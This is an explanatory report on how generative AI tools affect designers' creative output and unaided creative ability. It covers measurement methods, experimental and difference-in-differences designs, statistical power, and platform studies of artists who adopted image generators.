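# Generative AI and human creativity in design work: effects on creative output and on creative ability

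## Creative output, originality and creative ability: what the terms mean and how they are measured

Generative AI tools produce new text or images from a written request, called a prompt. Designers, illustrators and writers now use them in everyday work, and researchers in psychology, management and human–computer interaction study how the tools affect creative work and the people who do it.

A designer who makes posters for a small theatre has worked with an image generator for a year. The designer now makes more posters than before, and the theatre likes them better. Nobody knows whether the designer's unaided work would now be better than it was a year ago, about the same, or worse, because posters made with the generator give very little evidence of what the designer can do alone.

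Image generators such as Midjourney, DALL·E and Stable Diffusion learned from millions of captioned pictures. *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* describes how they encode associations between words and visual features, then build an image from the prompt in repeated steps. Chatbots such as ChatGPT supply slogans, story ideas and product concepts, and can also produce pictures. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling of Usefulness and Novelty*, cite interviews in which visual artists valued the tools for cutting repetitive work and exploring ideas. Designers in another study found the tools less suited to tasks that need precise iteration.

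That complaint follows the usual division of a design job into two stages, ideation and implementation. A tool can help with one stage and hinder the other. In ideation, the designer looks for possible solutions, which takes divergent thinking, or producing many different ideas from one starting point. In implementation, the designer works one of them into a finished piece, which takes convergent thinking, or narrowing the possibilities to a single solution.

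### Four outcomes

"AI makes designers more creative" can mean at least four things. It can mean that designers produce more work, that judges rate each piece as better or more original, or that the work of designers as a group becomes more varied (collective diversity). These three meanings concern assisted output, the work people produce while the tool is available. The phrase can also mean that the designers themselves have improved and would do better work than before, even without the tool, which is a claim about their unaided ability.

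The quality of each design and the variety across designs can move in opposite directions. Suppose every theatre in a city stages *Macbeth* and every designer asks the same image generator for something dark and misty. Each poster may be better than anything its designer drew before, while the posters become more alike. Whether any of the designers has become better or worse at drawing is a separate question.

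### Novelty and usefulness, person and product

Psychologists usually define something as creative if it is both new and useful or valuable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) traces the second condition to Kant's remark that "there can be original nonsense". A theatre poster in an unreadable typeface may be new, but it isn't useful if people can't tell where the theatre is. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds that what people count as novel and effective depends on the period, the culture and the evaluator's background.

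Some philosophers reject the usefulness condition. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird imagine an elaborate torture device that kills its victims too quickly to torture them. They argue that the device is no good even for its own purpose but may still be creative. Whether or not they are right, it is better to see novelty and usefulness separately, because a single "creativity score" that averages them can hide that one improved while the other stayed the same.

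"New" also has more than one meaning. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes ideas that are new to their maker from ideas that are new in history. Design studies mostly measure how unusual a piece is among others made for the same task, which is what originality means here. With generative AI, an idea can be new to a designer but unoriginal in this sense, because the same tool may have produced similar ideas for many other people.

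The word "creative" applies to both people and products. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common approach in which a person is creative to the extent that they produce creative products. Inferring designers' creativity from their work was reasonable when they produced the ideas and images themselves. When an AI generator contributes some of both, a good poster is evidence about the designer and the tool together, and assessing the designer alone requires a separate test.

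### Ratings by experts, clients and lay people

Researchers mostly measure the creativity of a piece by asking people to score it. The classic procedure is the Consensual Assessment Technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile set out in 1982. Several experts in the field independently rate a set of works, using only their own sense of which are more creative, and the researcher checks whether they agree. In studies of AI, the raters are usually also blind to which pieces had AI help.

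Agreement alone does not make the ratings valid. *Beyond New and Appropriate* (Kaufman and Baer, 2012) describes two studies in which experts and more than 100 college students without special training rated poems and short stories. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency and 0.7 is a common minimum, the full group of novices reached 0.94 for the poems, but their scores correlated only 0.22 with those of the poetry experts (0 would mean no relation). For the stories, the correlation with experts was 0.71, good enough for comparing groups. Ten novices picked at random reached a consistency of only 0.58 for poems and 0.53 for stories, both below the common minimum.

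It is unclear who the experts are in design. For car commercials, Kaufman and Baer ask whether the right judges are advertising people, carmakers, network executives, filmmakers or prospective buyers. Fu and colleagues, who had people design advertisements for a research group, used two sets of blind raters: five members of the group, acting as clients, and 155 online volunteers. Both sets rated similar statements, such as "This design is creative." For usefulness, the clients predicted how well the advertisement would perform in a campaign, while the volunteers said whether they would click on it.

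Other studies use different measures. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) scored very short stories for usefulness by combining each story's fit to its audience, the feasibility of turning it into a book and the likelihood that a publisher would do so. *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* scores creativity as novelty, relevance and complexity. When only one group has an image generator, including complexity may inflate that group's score, because the generator can add detail to a picture without adding an idea.

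Polish can also distort ratings of creativity. Jeffries (2015), in *A CAT with caveats*, tried the expert method on graphic design. In pilot studies, the judges' consistency was only .56 for T-shirt graphics and .69 for words expressed through typography. Jeffries suspected that judges differed in how much weight they gave to technical execution. In the main study, 16 professional designers rated 60 student works. Agreement was acceptable throughout, and it was higher among judges told to discount execution. This matters for research on AI because a generator gives even a weak idea a professional finish. If judges aren't told to discount that finish, part of any measured rise in creativity may be a rise in polish.

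Raters also often see only a small part of the work being judged. Each of Doshi and Hauser's 600 evaluators read six stories, and each of the volunteers in the advertisement study rated ten designs out of 105. Someone who sees one glowing jellyfish among ten advertisements may find it striking because the other nineteen jellyfish were shown to other people. Ratings of single pieces can therefore rise while the whole set becomes less varied, so researchers need to measure the set's variety separately.

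### Tests of divergent and convergent thinking

Researchers usually measure a person's creative ability by giving everyone the same small puzzle, rather than a design task such as making a poster. The best-known puzzle for divergent thinking is the Alternative Uses Test, in which participants have a few minutes to list as many unusual uses as they can for a common object. Fu and colleagues gave their participants two objects, with two minutes for each.

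Scorers then count the answers (fluency), count the categories into which the answers fall (flexibility), and judge how unusual the answers are (originality). For originality, the coders in *Characterizing Creative Thinking and Creative Achievements* rated every idea from 1 to 5. *Exploring the effect of microdosing psychedelics on creativity* uses rarity: two points for an answer that at most 1% of the other participants gave, one point for an answer from 1% to 5% of them, and nothing for anything more common. Here is how the rarity rule would work for one person's uses for a brick, with invented percentages:

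| Answer | Category | Others who gave it | Originality points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doorstop | Holding things in place | 40% | 0 |
| Paperweight | Holding things in place | 25% | 0 |
| Bookend | Holding things in place | 15% | 0 |
| Grind it up to colour paint | Raw material | 3% | 1 |
| Heat it and warm a bed with it | Storing heat | 0.5% | 2 |

This person scores 5 for fluency, 3 for flexibility and 3 for originality.

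The three scores depend on one another. People who write more answers have more chances to hit on a rare one, so a high originality total may only reflect speed. *Investigation of response aggregation methods in divergent thinking assessments* compares ways of reducing this effect. One way is to average the points per answer, but this lowers the score of people who add common answers to their rare ones. The person in the table averages 0.6 points per answer, and would have averaged 1.5 by leaving out the doorstop, the paperweight and the bookend. Rarity also depends on the size of the sample. In a group of forty, one person is more than 2% of the group, so only an answer that nobody else gave can earn two points.

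Tests of convergent thinking use puzzles with right answers. In an anagram test, participants rearrange the letters of one word to make another, such as "lamp" into "palm", and solve as many as they can in the time allowed. In the Remote Associates Test, they find one word that goes with three others, such as "blue" for "blood", "music" and "cheese". Wu, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Review of Creativity-Related Studies Applying the Remote Associates Test*, note that scoring is quick and objective, with one point per correct answer over 30 questions. They also report that researchers still dispute what the test measures. Scores rise with intelligence test scores and, in some studies, with divergent thinking.

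It is uncertain how well these measures apply to design work. Scores for divergent thinking and records of real creative achievement are typically only modestly correlated, according to *Do dimensional psychopathology measures relate to creative achievement or divergent thinking?* Professional work also draws on knowledge of the field, and asking designers to list uses for a brick does not test whether they can still lay out a balanced page. If a designer's score held steady after months of using an image generator, that would be mild evidence that their general ability to find ideas had not declined, but their eye for layout could still have suffered. Some studies add a questionnaire on creative self-efficacy, a person's belief in their own ability to produce creative work, but this belief can change without a matching change in skill.

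### Similarity computed from embeddings

Collective diversity is a property of a whole set of works, and reading hundreds of stories against one another is slow. Most researchers let a computer do it. A trained model turns each text or picture into an embedding, a long list of numbers, in such a way that items with similar content tend to get similar lists. For *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a comparison of language models on marketing tasks, each response became a list of 1,024 numbers. One can picture each list as an arrow, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows **a** and **b** then serves as their similarity:

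$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b})=\frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\|\mathbf{a}\|\,\|\mathbf{b}\|}$$

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists. The bottom is the product of the two arrows' lengths. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

In a simplified example where each embedding has only two numbers, three poster ideas are A = (3, 4), B = (4, 3) and C = (0, 5). Each vector has length 5, so the cosine similarity of A and B is (3×4 + 4×3)/(5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96. For A and C it is 20/25 = 0.80, and for B and C it is 15/25 = 0.60. The average similarity is about 0.79, so the average distance, which is 1 minus the similarity, is about 0.21. Replacing C with an idea at (1, 1), whose direction lies between those of A and B, lowers the average distance to about 0.02, even though A and B are unchanged.

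Other methods also turn cosines into a diversity score. Doshi and Hauser compared each story with the average embedding of all the other stories in its group. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a method that links any two ideas whose cosine exceeds 0.80 and counts each linked cluster as one concept. In the example, A and B form one concept, and C forms another because its cosine with A is exactly 0.80, not above it. At a threshold of 0.75, all three would count as one concept. A count of "unique ideas" therefore means little without its threshold.

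More seriously, cosine may not measure what readers would call similarity. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, proved that the values can be arbitrary for some simple linear models, and warned against using them blindly with more complex ones. Text length also affects the values. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) cites evidence that the embeddings of longer texts are closer together, so if people write more with a chatbot, their texts may look more alike even if they share no ideas. A fixed format, such as the eight-sentence stories in Doshi and Hauser's experiment, limits this problem.

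Comparisons with human judgment are mixed. *StructSim* (2026) describes a method that compares the purpose, mechanism and implementation of ideas separately, and it matched experts' judgments better than embeddings of whole ideas did. However, *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reports a test of whether cosine measures only style. After a language model rephrased 400 product ideas, some by people and some by GPT-4, 80% to 90% of the difference in diversity between the two sources remained, so cosine was evidently measuring subject matter. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) recounts an earlier test in which cosine was the best automatic measure of diversity in content but still trailed human raters. It seems reasonable to trust cosine for comparing groups that did the same task at the same length, but to put little weight on the size of the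 number.

### Two views of what the tools do to designers

Many researchers and designers expect generative AI tools to widen what people can make. People tend to search for ideas close to what they already know, and *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* argues that a generator can quickly show them a much larger range of solutions. That should reduce design fixation, in which a designer unintentionally sticks to an example or a first idea. Doshi and Hauser describe AI ideas as a possible "springboard" that also gets a writer past the blank page. Those who expect a lasting benefit add that people learn from examples, as apprentices do from finished work. A designer who sees forty layouts for a brief may pick up arrangements that no teacher showed them, and would keep that knowledge when working without the tool.

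The opposing view starts from how people acquire creative skill. Kaufman and Baer cite research that puts about ten years of practice and active experimentation between entering a field and making a substantial contribution to it. A designer who leaves the search for ideas to a generator loses that practice. Psychologists call this delegation cognitive offloading, and Fu and colleagues cite warnings that it leads to dependence, as well as junior designers' worries about losing skills and having fewer chances to build them. The work itself may also suffer if the generator's first suggestion anchors the designer and narrows the search that the tool was supposed to widen.

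Generative AI's effect on a designer's creative ability depends largely on which part of the thinking the tool takes over and what the designer does with the time saved. A designer who rejects thirty images and redraws the thirty-first is still exercising judgment about composition, perhaps more than before, while one who accepts the second image has skipped most of that. Theatre posters made with the generator could improve whether using it maintains the designer's own ability or weakens it. Without the generator, the designer should be at least as good as a year earlier if ability has been maintained, and worse if it has weakened.

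## How studies separate the effect on the work from the effect on the person

To find out how a year of using the generator has affected the theatre designer's ability, we would need to compare a poster the designer makes now without it with the one they could have made after a year of working without it. Comparing the new poster with one from a year ago isn't enough, because a year of practice without the generator would probably have improved the designer's work. If the new poster is only as good as the old one, using the tool may have kept the designer from improving. Nobody can observe how good a single person would have become otherwise, so researchers estimate it by comparing groups.

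### Two effects

Let Y(h, a) be the score a designer would get for a piece. Here h is the designer's history: "AI" if they made their earlier pieces with the tool, and "own" if they made them without it. The letter a is 1 if the tool is available for the present piece and 0 if it isn't. The effect on the work is then

$$W=\mathbb{E}\,[\,Y(h,1)-Y(h,0)\,]$$

and the effect on the person is

$$P=\mathbb{E}\,[\,Y(\text{AI},0)-Y(\text{own},0)\,]$$

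where E stands for the average over people. W keeps the past the same and changes whether the tool is there today. P leaves the tool out today and changes the past.

A researcher cannot infer P, the effect on the person, from W, the effect on the work. Suppose new users average 50 points alone and 70 with a generator, so W is 20. Six months later, designers who worked without the tool average 55 unaided. Those who used it might average 60, 50 or 40 unaided, which would make P +5, −5 or −15. W would be 20 in all three cases, because it was measured before anyone had used the tool for six months. Among long-term users, W can also grow because their unaided work has got worse. If their assisted average stays at 70 while their unaided average falls from 50 to 40, W rises from 20 to 30.

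Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, defines a very similar pair of effects for people who use AI to check factual claims, and adds that P depends on what the comparison group did. In Trattner's hypothetical example, people later judge 70% of new claims correctly after practising with AI, 70% after practising without it, and 60% after doing something unrelated. The AI users do no better than those who practised without AI, but ten points better than those who didn't practise. The relevant comparison is practice without AI for a designer who would otherwise have drawn the posters by hand, and no practice for a theatre manager who would otherwise have made no posters.

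### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented. Researchers randomly divide designers into two groups, test everyone without AI, give one group a generator for a design task, and then test everyone without AI again.

| Group | Unaided, before | During the task | Unaided, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 50 | 70 | 52 |
| Control | 50 | 54 | 57 |

The effect on the work is 70 − 54 = 16 points in favour of AI. The effect on the person is 2 − 7 = −5 points, because the AI group's unaided score rose by 2 points while the control group gained 7 from the practice. Someone who compared only the AI group's two unaided scores would see the 2-point gain and conclude that the tool had done no harm. If the AI group had finished at 48, the same comparison would have shown a loss of 2 points, when the true effect was −9.

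Members of the AI group finished slightly better than they began, so the effect of −5 means that they missed most of the improvement they would otherwise have made, not that they lost skill. *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) reports a proposal to separate "never-skilling", the failure to acquire a basic competence, from the deskilling of people who already have it. A student designer is more exposed to never-skilling, and a designer with twenty years' experience is more exposed to deskilling.

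Psychologists call improvement from repetition alone a practice effect or retest effect. *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects* explains that studies of training courses often include a group that only takes the tests, so that researchers can subtract this effect. The effect can be large in tests of creativity. In *The Role of Mind Wandering During Incubation*, 85 people listed unusual uses for objects, took a break and then did the test again. Even with new objects, the number of ideas rose by 0.47 standard deviations and originality by 0.52. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.) Some of that rise may have come from the break.

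Scores do not always rise on a second attempt, however. *A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures* reports no significant practice effect for 14 of 24 measures and significantly worse second attempts on a few. If tiredness had lowered the control group's score in the table from 50 to 47, and the AI group's had fallen from 50 to 48, the before-and-after comparison would have suggested that AI caused a 2-point loss, even though the AI group finished a point ahead of the control group. Researchers can't safely guess whether the control group's score will rise or fall, so they have to measure the change.

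Riva and colleagues cite a well-known study of doctors who began to use AI routinely to spot growths during colonoscopies. After they started, the share of examinations without AI in which they found a growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. That is worrying, but the study had no comparison group over the same months, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the fall was due to AI.

### Random assignment with a final unaided test

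The most direct way to estimate P is to assign people at random to work with or without AI, then test all of them without it, as in the worked example. With enough people, random assignment makes the groups similar in talent, experience and enthusiasm, so the difference between their final scores estimates the effect of the earlier sessions. A test at the start makes the estimate more precise but isn't essential. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) used this design with 1,100 people. Participants worked through several rounds with or without AI help, played the game Snake for a minute, then did the same kind of task without AI.

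The final test has to use new tasks, or it may only measure whether people remember the AI's answers. If the tests before and after use different tasks, researchers should also have half the participants do them in the reverse order. Otherwise a difference in difficulty between the tasks can look like a gain or loss in ability.

To measure the effect on the person, an experiment needs both random assignment and a final task done without AI. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, had 168 illustrators make one picture without AI and a second with access to an image generator, while 51 randomly chosen controls made both without it. The controls show the effect of making a second attempt. But the AI group still had the generator for its last picture, so the experiment can estimate the effect on the work but not the effect on the person.

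About 79% of the illustrators with access used the generator. Comparing only those users with the controls would lose the benefit of random assignment, because the users chose the tool and the controls had no choice. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who didn't keeps that benefit but understates the effect on users. A 10-point change among users, with no change among the rest, would appear as about 8 points. People who drop out before the final test cause a similar problem, especially if those who found unaided work hardest are the most likely to leave.

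Most such experiments are short, which is their main weakness. Kumar and colleagues' test of divergent thinking took about 12 minutes in all. Random assignment gives good evidence about the effect of those minutes, but we can only guess whether a year of daily use would affect a designer the same way.

### Crossover designs and carry-over

In a crossover study, half of the participants begin with AI and half without, and then they switch. Each person is compared with themselves, so differences in talent between people largely cancel out. According to *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis*, a crossover can in theory match the precision of a two-group trial with half as many people, or fewer when a person's two scores tend to be similar. Fu and colleagues' advertising study was a crossover with 36 people, who took the creativity tests after each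 session.

The crossover design is efficient for measuring W but poorly suited to measuring P, because the first session can still influence people during the second, an effect called carry-over. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* recommends crossovers only for treatments whose effect disappears fairly soon after they stop, as a painkiller's does. An effect that disappeared during a short break would hardly count as a loss of skill, so crossovers become less suitable the longer the harm lasts.

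Simple algebra shows how much of the harm the design can miss. Let m be the usual score on an unaided test, g the practice gain between the first test and the second, and p the effect of an AI session on the test right after it. Let k be the share of p that remains at the other test.

| Order | First unaided test | Second unaided test | Test after AI minus test after no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | m + p | m + g + kp | (1 − k)p − g |
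| AI second | m | m + g + p | p + g |

Averaging the last column over equal groups gives p(1 − k/2). The practice gain cancels, which is why researchers vary the order, but any effect that lasts until the second test shrinks the estimate. If an AI session lowers scores by 6 points and the effect vanishes before the second test (k = 0), the crossover estimate is a loss of 6. If the full effect lasts (k = 1), the estimate is a loss of only 3, because the people who began with AI are still impaired when they take their comparison test.

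Medical researchers insert a "washout" period between treatments so that the first can wear off. A longer break between design sessions would let tiredness and memories fade, but it wouldn't restore a lost skill. Researchers can instead compare only the first tests, taken before anyone switches conditions. That avoids carry-over but loses the crossover's main advantage, because it compares 18 people with 18 others instead of comparing each person with themselves.

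Keeping the order fixed is even worse. In a study that Trattner describes, people judged four claims with AI and then four without it. In one group, accuracy was 88.6% on the assisted claims and 69.2% on the unassisted ones. The 19.4-point gap combines the loss of the AI's answers with the effects of practice, tiredness and anything carried over from the first four claims, and the data provide no way to separate them.

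### Difference-in-differences on platform data

Experiments rarely last long enough to follow a career. Art-sharing platforms hold years of uploads, but the artists on them choose for themselves whether to use AI. Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025), in *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, for example, compared artists who took up AI with similar artists who didn't. A common method for such data is difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed:

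$$\hat{\tau}=(\bar{Y}_{\text{adopters, after}}-\bar{Y}_{\text{adopters, before}})-(\bar{Y}_{\text{others, after}}-\bar{Y}_{\text{others, before}})$$

Each Ȳ is an average, such as uploads per month. Suppose adopters go from 20 uploads a month to 26, and non-adopters go from 10 to 14. The estimate is 6 − 4 = 2 extra uploads a month. Adopters uploaded twice as much to begin with, but this doesn't affect the estimate, because the formula subtracts each group's starting level.

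What does matter is whether the two groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, write this parallel-trends assumption as follows, with Y(0) for the output an artist would have without the tool:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y_{\text{after}}(0)-Y_{\text{before}}(0)\mid\text{adopters}]=\mathbb{E}[Y_{\text{after}}(0)-Y_{\text{before}}(0)\mid\text{others}]$$

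Researchers can't check this equation directly because they can't observe what adopters would have produced without the tool. An artist who subscribes to a generator just before a busy season would have uploaded more anyway, but the formula attributes the whole increase to AI. In *Selection and parallel trends*, Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022) work out which ways of choosing a treatment are compatible with the assumption. They describe a trade-off between assumptions about why people adopt and assumptions about how outcomes change over time.

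Researchers usually check whether the groups followed the same trend before adoption. Roth and colleagues warn that these checks often have too little data to detect a difference in trend, so passing one is weak reassurance. They also point out that when people adopt in different months, the standard regression partly uses early adopters as the comparison for later ones. In bad cases, its estimate can be negative even when the effect on every individual is positive. Newer methods compare adopters only with people who haven't adopted yet.

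Whether the assumption holds also depends on the scale. *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) explains that trends that are parallel on one scale are usually not parallel on another. In the example above, the others' uploads grew by 40%. If adopters' uploads would also have grown by 40% without AI, they would have reached 28 a month, so the actual 26 means that AI reduced their output by 2. The same four averages give an effect of +2 or −2, depending on whether artists' output tends to grow by equal amounts or by equal percentages.

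AI may also affect artists who don't use it. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied artists on the Japanese platform Pixiv who did not use AI. After the launch of an image generator that suited illustration much better than comics, illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to those of comic artists. Suppose that competition from AI cuts non-adopters' uploads from 10 a month to 9 while adopters stay at 10. A difference-in-differences estimate would then be that the tool added one upload a month, even though adopters upload no more than before.

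Even a convincing estimate from platform data usually measures work made with AI, because adopters still have the tool when they make the later work. An outage occasionally lets researchers measure unaided work. Riva and colleagues describe a company that introduced an AI assistant to 5,172 customer-support agents in stages. When the system went down, agents who had been using it kept part of their productivity gain, which suggests that they had learned something from it. Art platforms have no equivalent record of the same illustrators working without their generators.

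### Surveys of perceived decline

Asking designers whether their skills have declined is inexpensive and can cover years of real work. It can also show what people have stopped doing, such as sketching by hand before opening a laptop, which no test of final scores would show. But respondents have to compare their current abilities with their memory of past ones, and seeing polished AI images every day may make them feel less able even if their skills have not declined.

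Kumar and colleagues' experiment on divergent thinking shows that people's feelings about their own creativity can be a misleading measure of AI's effect. Participants estimated, before and after the experiment, what percentage of humans they were more creative than. The average estimate fell in every group, including the one that had no AI help. A researcher who surveyed only AI users could have attributed the fall to AI.

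A survey taken at one moment can link AI use to a score but can't show what causes the link. Riva and colleagues cite a survey of 666 people in which frequent AI users scored lower on critical thinking. Heavy use may weaken critical thinking, people who think less critically may rely more on AI, or something else, such as a heavy workload, may cause both. For designers, such surveys are therefore more useful for suggesting which skills to test than as evidence that any skill has declined.

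### What 36 people can and cannot show

When a study finds no significant difference in unaided ability, the next thing to ask is how large a difference it could have found. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. If everyone is tested in both conditions, the smallest effect that n people can detect at those levels is roughly

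$$d\approx\frac{1.96+0.84}{\sqrt{n}}=\frac{2.8}{\sqrt{36}}\approx 0.47$$

for n = 36. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Strictly, d is in standard deviations of each person's difference between the two conditions. To convert it to standard deviations of the scores themselves, one multiplies by √(2(1 − r)), where r is the correlation between a person's two scores. Among Chen and colleagues' controls, the correlation between the two illustrations was 0.43, which would make the detectable effect almost exactly 0.5.

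Half a standard deviation is a lot. A designer in the middle of the field who lost that much would fall below about 69% of their peers. Smaller losses could still matter over a career, and 36 people would usually miss them:

| True effect (standard deviations of the differences) | Chance that 36 people detect it | People needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85% | about 30 |
| 0.3 | 44% | about 90 |
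| 0.2 | 22% | about 200 |

Carry-over makes a loss even harder to detect. If a loss of half a standard deviation lasts through both halves of a crossover, it appears as a quarter of a standard deviation, which a study of 36 people would detect only about a third of the time. Comparing only the first tests leaves 18 people in each group, and the effect would have to be more than 0.9 standard deviations for the study to have 80% power. Kumar and colleagues assigned each participant to only one of three groups, and calculated that they needed 460 people for 70% power in one experiment and 640 for 80% power in the other.

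A null result from 36 people therefore doesn't show that ability is unharmed. Even if the average difference were exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.33 to +0.33 standard deviations, so the data would still be consistent with a loss of a quarter of a standard deviation. To support a claim of "no meaningful effect", Trattner recommends choosing in advance the largest difference that would be too small to matter, then checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within that limit. With 36 people, the interval extends at least 0.27 standard deviations on each side of the estimate, so it can't fit within a limit of 0.2. Trattner's example was inconclusive on this test with a limit of five percentage points, although 474 people had returned for the delayed session.

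### A dip minutes after a session

If AI users do worse than controls as soon as the tool is removed, even in a large study, they may have lost ability, or they may be tired or have stopped trying. Riva and colleagues describe experiments in which 1,222 people solved short arithmetic and reading tasks. After about ten minutes with an AI assistant, people who lost access to it solved fewer problems and gave up more often than those who had never had it. People are unlikely to forget arithmetic in ten minutes, and Riva and colleagues note that the drop may reflect motivation or adjustment to the new conditions.

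Separate evidence supports the motivational explanation. *Research*, an article on generative AI at work from the American Association for Physician Leadership, reports on a study of over 3,500 people in which AI improved performance, but people were less motivated and more bored when they moved on to tasks without it. A designer who has just watched a generator produce thirty images may be especially bored by listing uses for a brick and stop early.

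Tiredness can also hide a loss of ability. The control group has done all the work itself and may be more tired than the AI group by the final test. If tiredness lowers the control group's score by 4 points and a loss of ability lowers the AI group's score by the same amount, the two groups score the same and the study reports no effect.

A delayed test helps distinguish a lost skill from tiredness or boredom. Tiredness and most of the boredom should be gone by the next morning, but a lost skill should still be missing. Trattner suggests waiting 7 to 14 days, using new tasks, and keeping similar AI tools out of the test. Boredom might return as soon as people face unaided work again, so researchers can also pay people for good answers and record how long they keep trying. If payment closes the gap, reduced effort probably accounted for a large part of it.

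Delaying the test also creates problems, because people may use AI or practise without it in the meantime, and those who return may differ from those who don't. A gap that remains after a week is much better evidence of changed ability than one found after a minute, but a few days of ordinary practice may still close it. To find out whether a year with a generator changes what designers can do alone, researchers would need to assign them to work with or without one for about a year, then test them more than once after taking it away.

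## Artists who adopted image generators on a sharing platform

Zhou and Lee (2024), in *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, analysed more than 4 million works by over 53,000 artists on one of the largest art-sharing sites. Their study provided early large-scale evidence that artists post more after they adopt AI. Like most platform data, theirs mainly shows what artists produce with AI's help.

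The site encourages artists to tag works they made with AI. Zhou and Lee searched titles and tags for words such as "Midjourney" and "Stable Diffusion", and added works posted in communities devoted to AI art. They treated all works posted before January 2021, when the first DALL·E appeared, as made without AI. They found about 5,800 known adopters and dated each artist's adoption from their first AI post. They used difference-in-differences to compare adopters with other artists.

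### More works and more favourites

In the month of adoption, the average adopter posted about 7 more works than the comparison predicted. The next month, the gain was about 15 works, which doubled the artist's usual output. The increase then shrank, settling at about 25% according to *Generative AI, Human Creativity and Art*, a summary from Lee's own Digital Business Institute. These figures count every post equally, regardless of how long the work took to make.

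Zhou and Lee measured viewers' reactions by the share of views that led someone to mark the work as a favourite within two weeks. Before artists adopted image generators, the rate was about 2%. It didn't change significantly in the first three months after adoption, but by the sixth month it had reached about 3%, which the paper reports as a 50% rise in value.

Favourites were slightly less concentrated among adopters than among artists who never adopted image generators. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all artists receive the same number of favourites and 1 when one artist receives them all, was 0.794 for adopters and 0.807 for non-adopters. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.067).

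### Peak and average novelty

To test whether the new works were also more original, Zhou and Lee measured the novelty of their content and their visual novelty separately. For content, one AI model wrote a short description of each picture, and a second turned the description into an embedding. They then computed the cosine distance between each new work's embedding and that of every earlier work in a reference set. The set began with works from before April 2022, when almost nobody on the site used AI, and they added new works each month. For visual novelty, a different model produced the embedding directly from the image, so it reflected style as well as subject.

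For each work, the program kept the average distance and the largest distance. Compared with non-adopters, adopters' average content novelty fell, while their peak content novelty rose. The rise was only marginally significant and appeared in the first several months. Visual novelty fell both on average and at its peak.

The two results for content can both be true. The example below uses invented numbers and simplifies the measure to one novelty score per work. In it, an artist posts four works in a month before adopting AI and ten in a month afterwards.

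| Month | Novelty of each work | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.6 |
| After | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.8 |

The artist has made one picture more unusual than any from the earlier month, along with many ordinary ones. The number of works scoring at least 0.6 has risen from one to two, but their share has fallen from 25% to 20%.

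An artist's peak score can also rise just because the artist makes more works. If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of four works would average 0.80 and the best of ten would average 0.91, even if the artist was no more inventive on each attempt. The fall in peak visual novelty is more striking as a result, because adopters strayed less from familiar styles despite making more attempts. Zhou and Lee suggest that artists settle on prompts that reliably produce a particular look, and that many download versions of a model that someone has already tuned to one style.

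Two very different paintings of a dragon on a roof may receive the same description, and would then count as the same idea under the content measure. An original treatment of a common subject therefore scores low for content, and only the visual measure can detect its originality.

Adopters whose content became more novel tended to gain more favourites, whether or not their earlier ideas had been unusual. By contrast, artists who already had the most unusual visual style tended to lose favourites if they used AI to make it even more unusual. Zhou and Lee take this as a sign that, with a generator, finding ideas and choosing among the results matter more than skill in execution. The evidence is correlational, and they saw only the works that artists posted, not those they discarded.

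### Who adds the new ideas

A rising peak might come from a few exceptional artists, whom Zhou and colleagues called "masterminds", or from many people who each have an occasional lucky find, whom they called a "hive mind". They tested this in their follow-up, which covered 31,076 artists from August 2021 to December 2023.

To decide which works were at the edge of what anyone had made, they again turned a description of each picture into an embedding, this time of 384 numbers. They then compressed each embedding to five numbers to make the geometry manageable. Each picture became a point in a five-dimensional space, together with 21,384 historical paintings that stood for ideas already available to everyone.

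The "idea frontier" was the convex hull of all the points, which is the smallest convex shape that contains them. In two dimensions, it is like a rubber band stretched around pins on a board. The pins at the band's corners are the frontier works, and a new pin counts as a new idea only if it pushes the band outwards. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this measure misses valuable combinations of existing ideas, such as Picasso's synthesis of Western and African art, which might lie well inside the band.

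Before the first version of Midjourney appeared in February 2022, future adopters and similar non-adopters had frontiers of about the same size. Midjourney's release made no immediate difference. The adopters' frontier began to grow faster only after Stable Diffusion 1.5 came out in October 2022. That model was open, so artists could retrain it on unusual subjects and share their versions, which may explain the timing.

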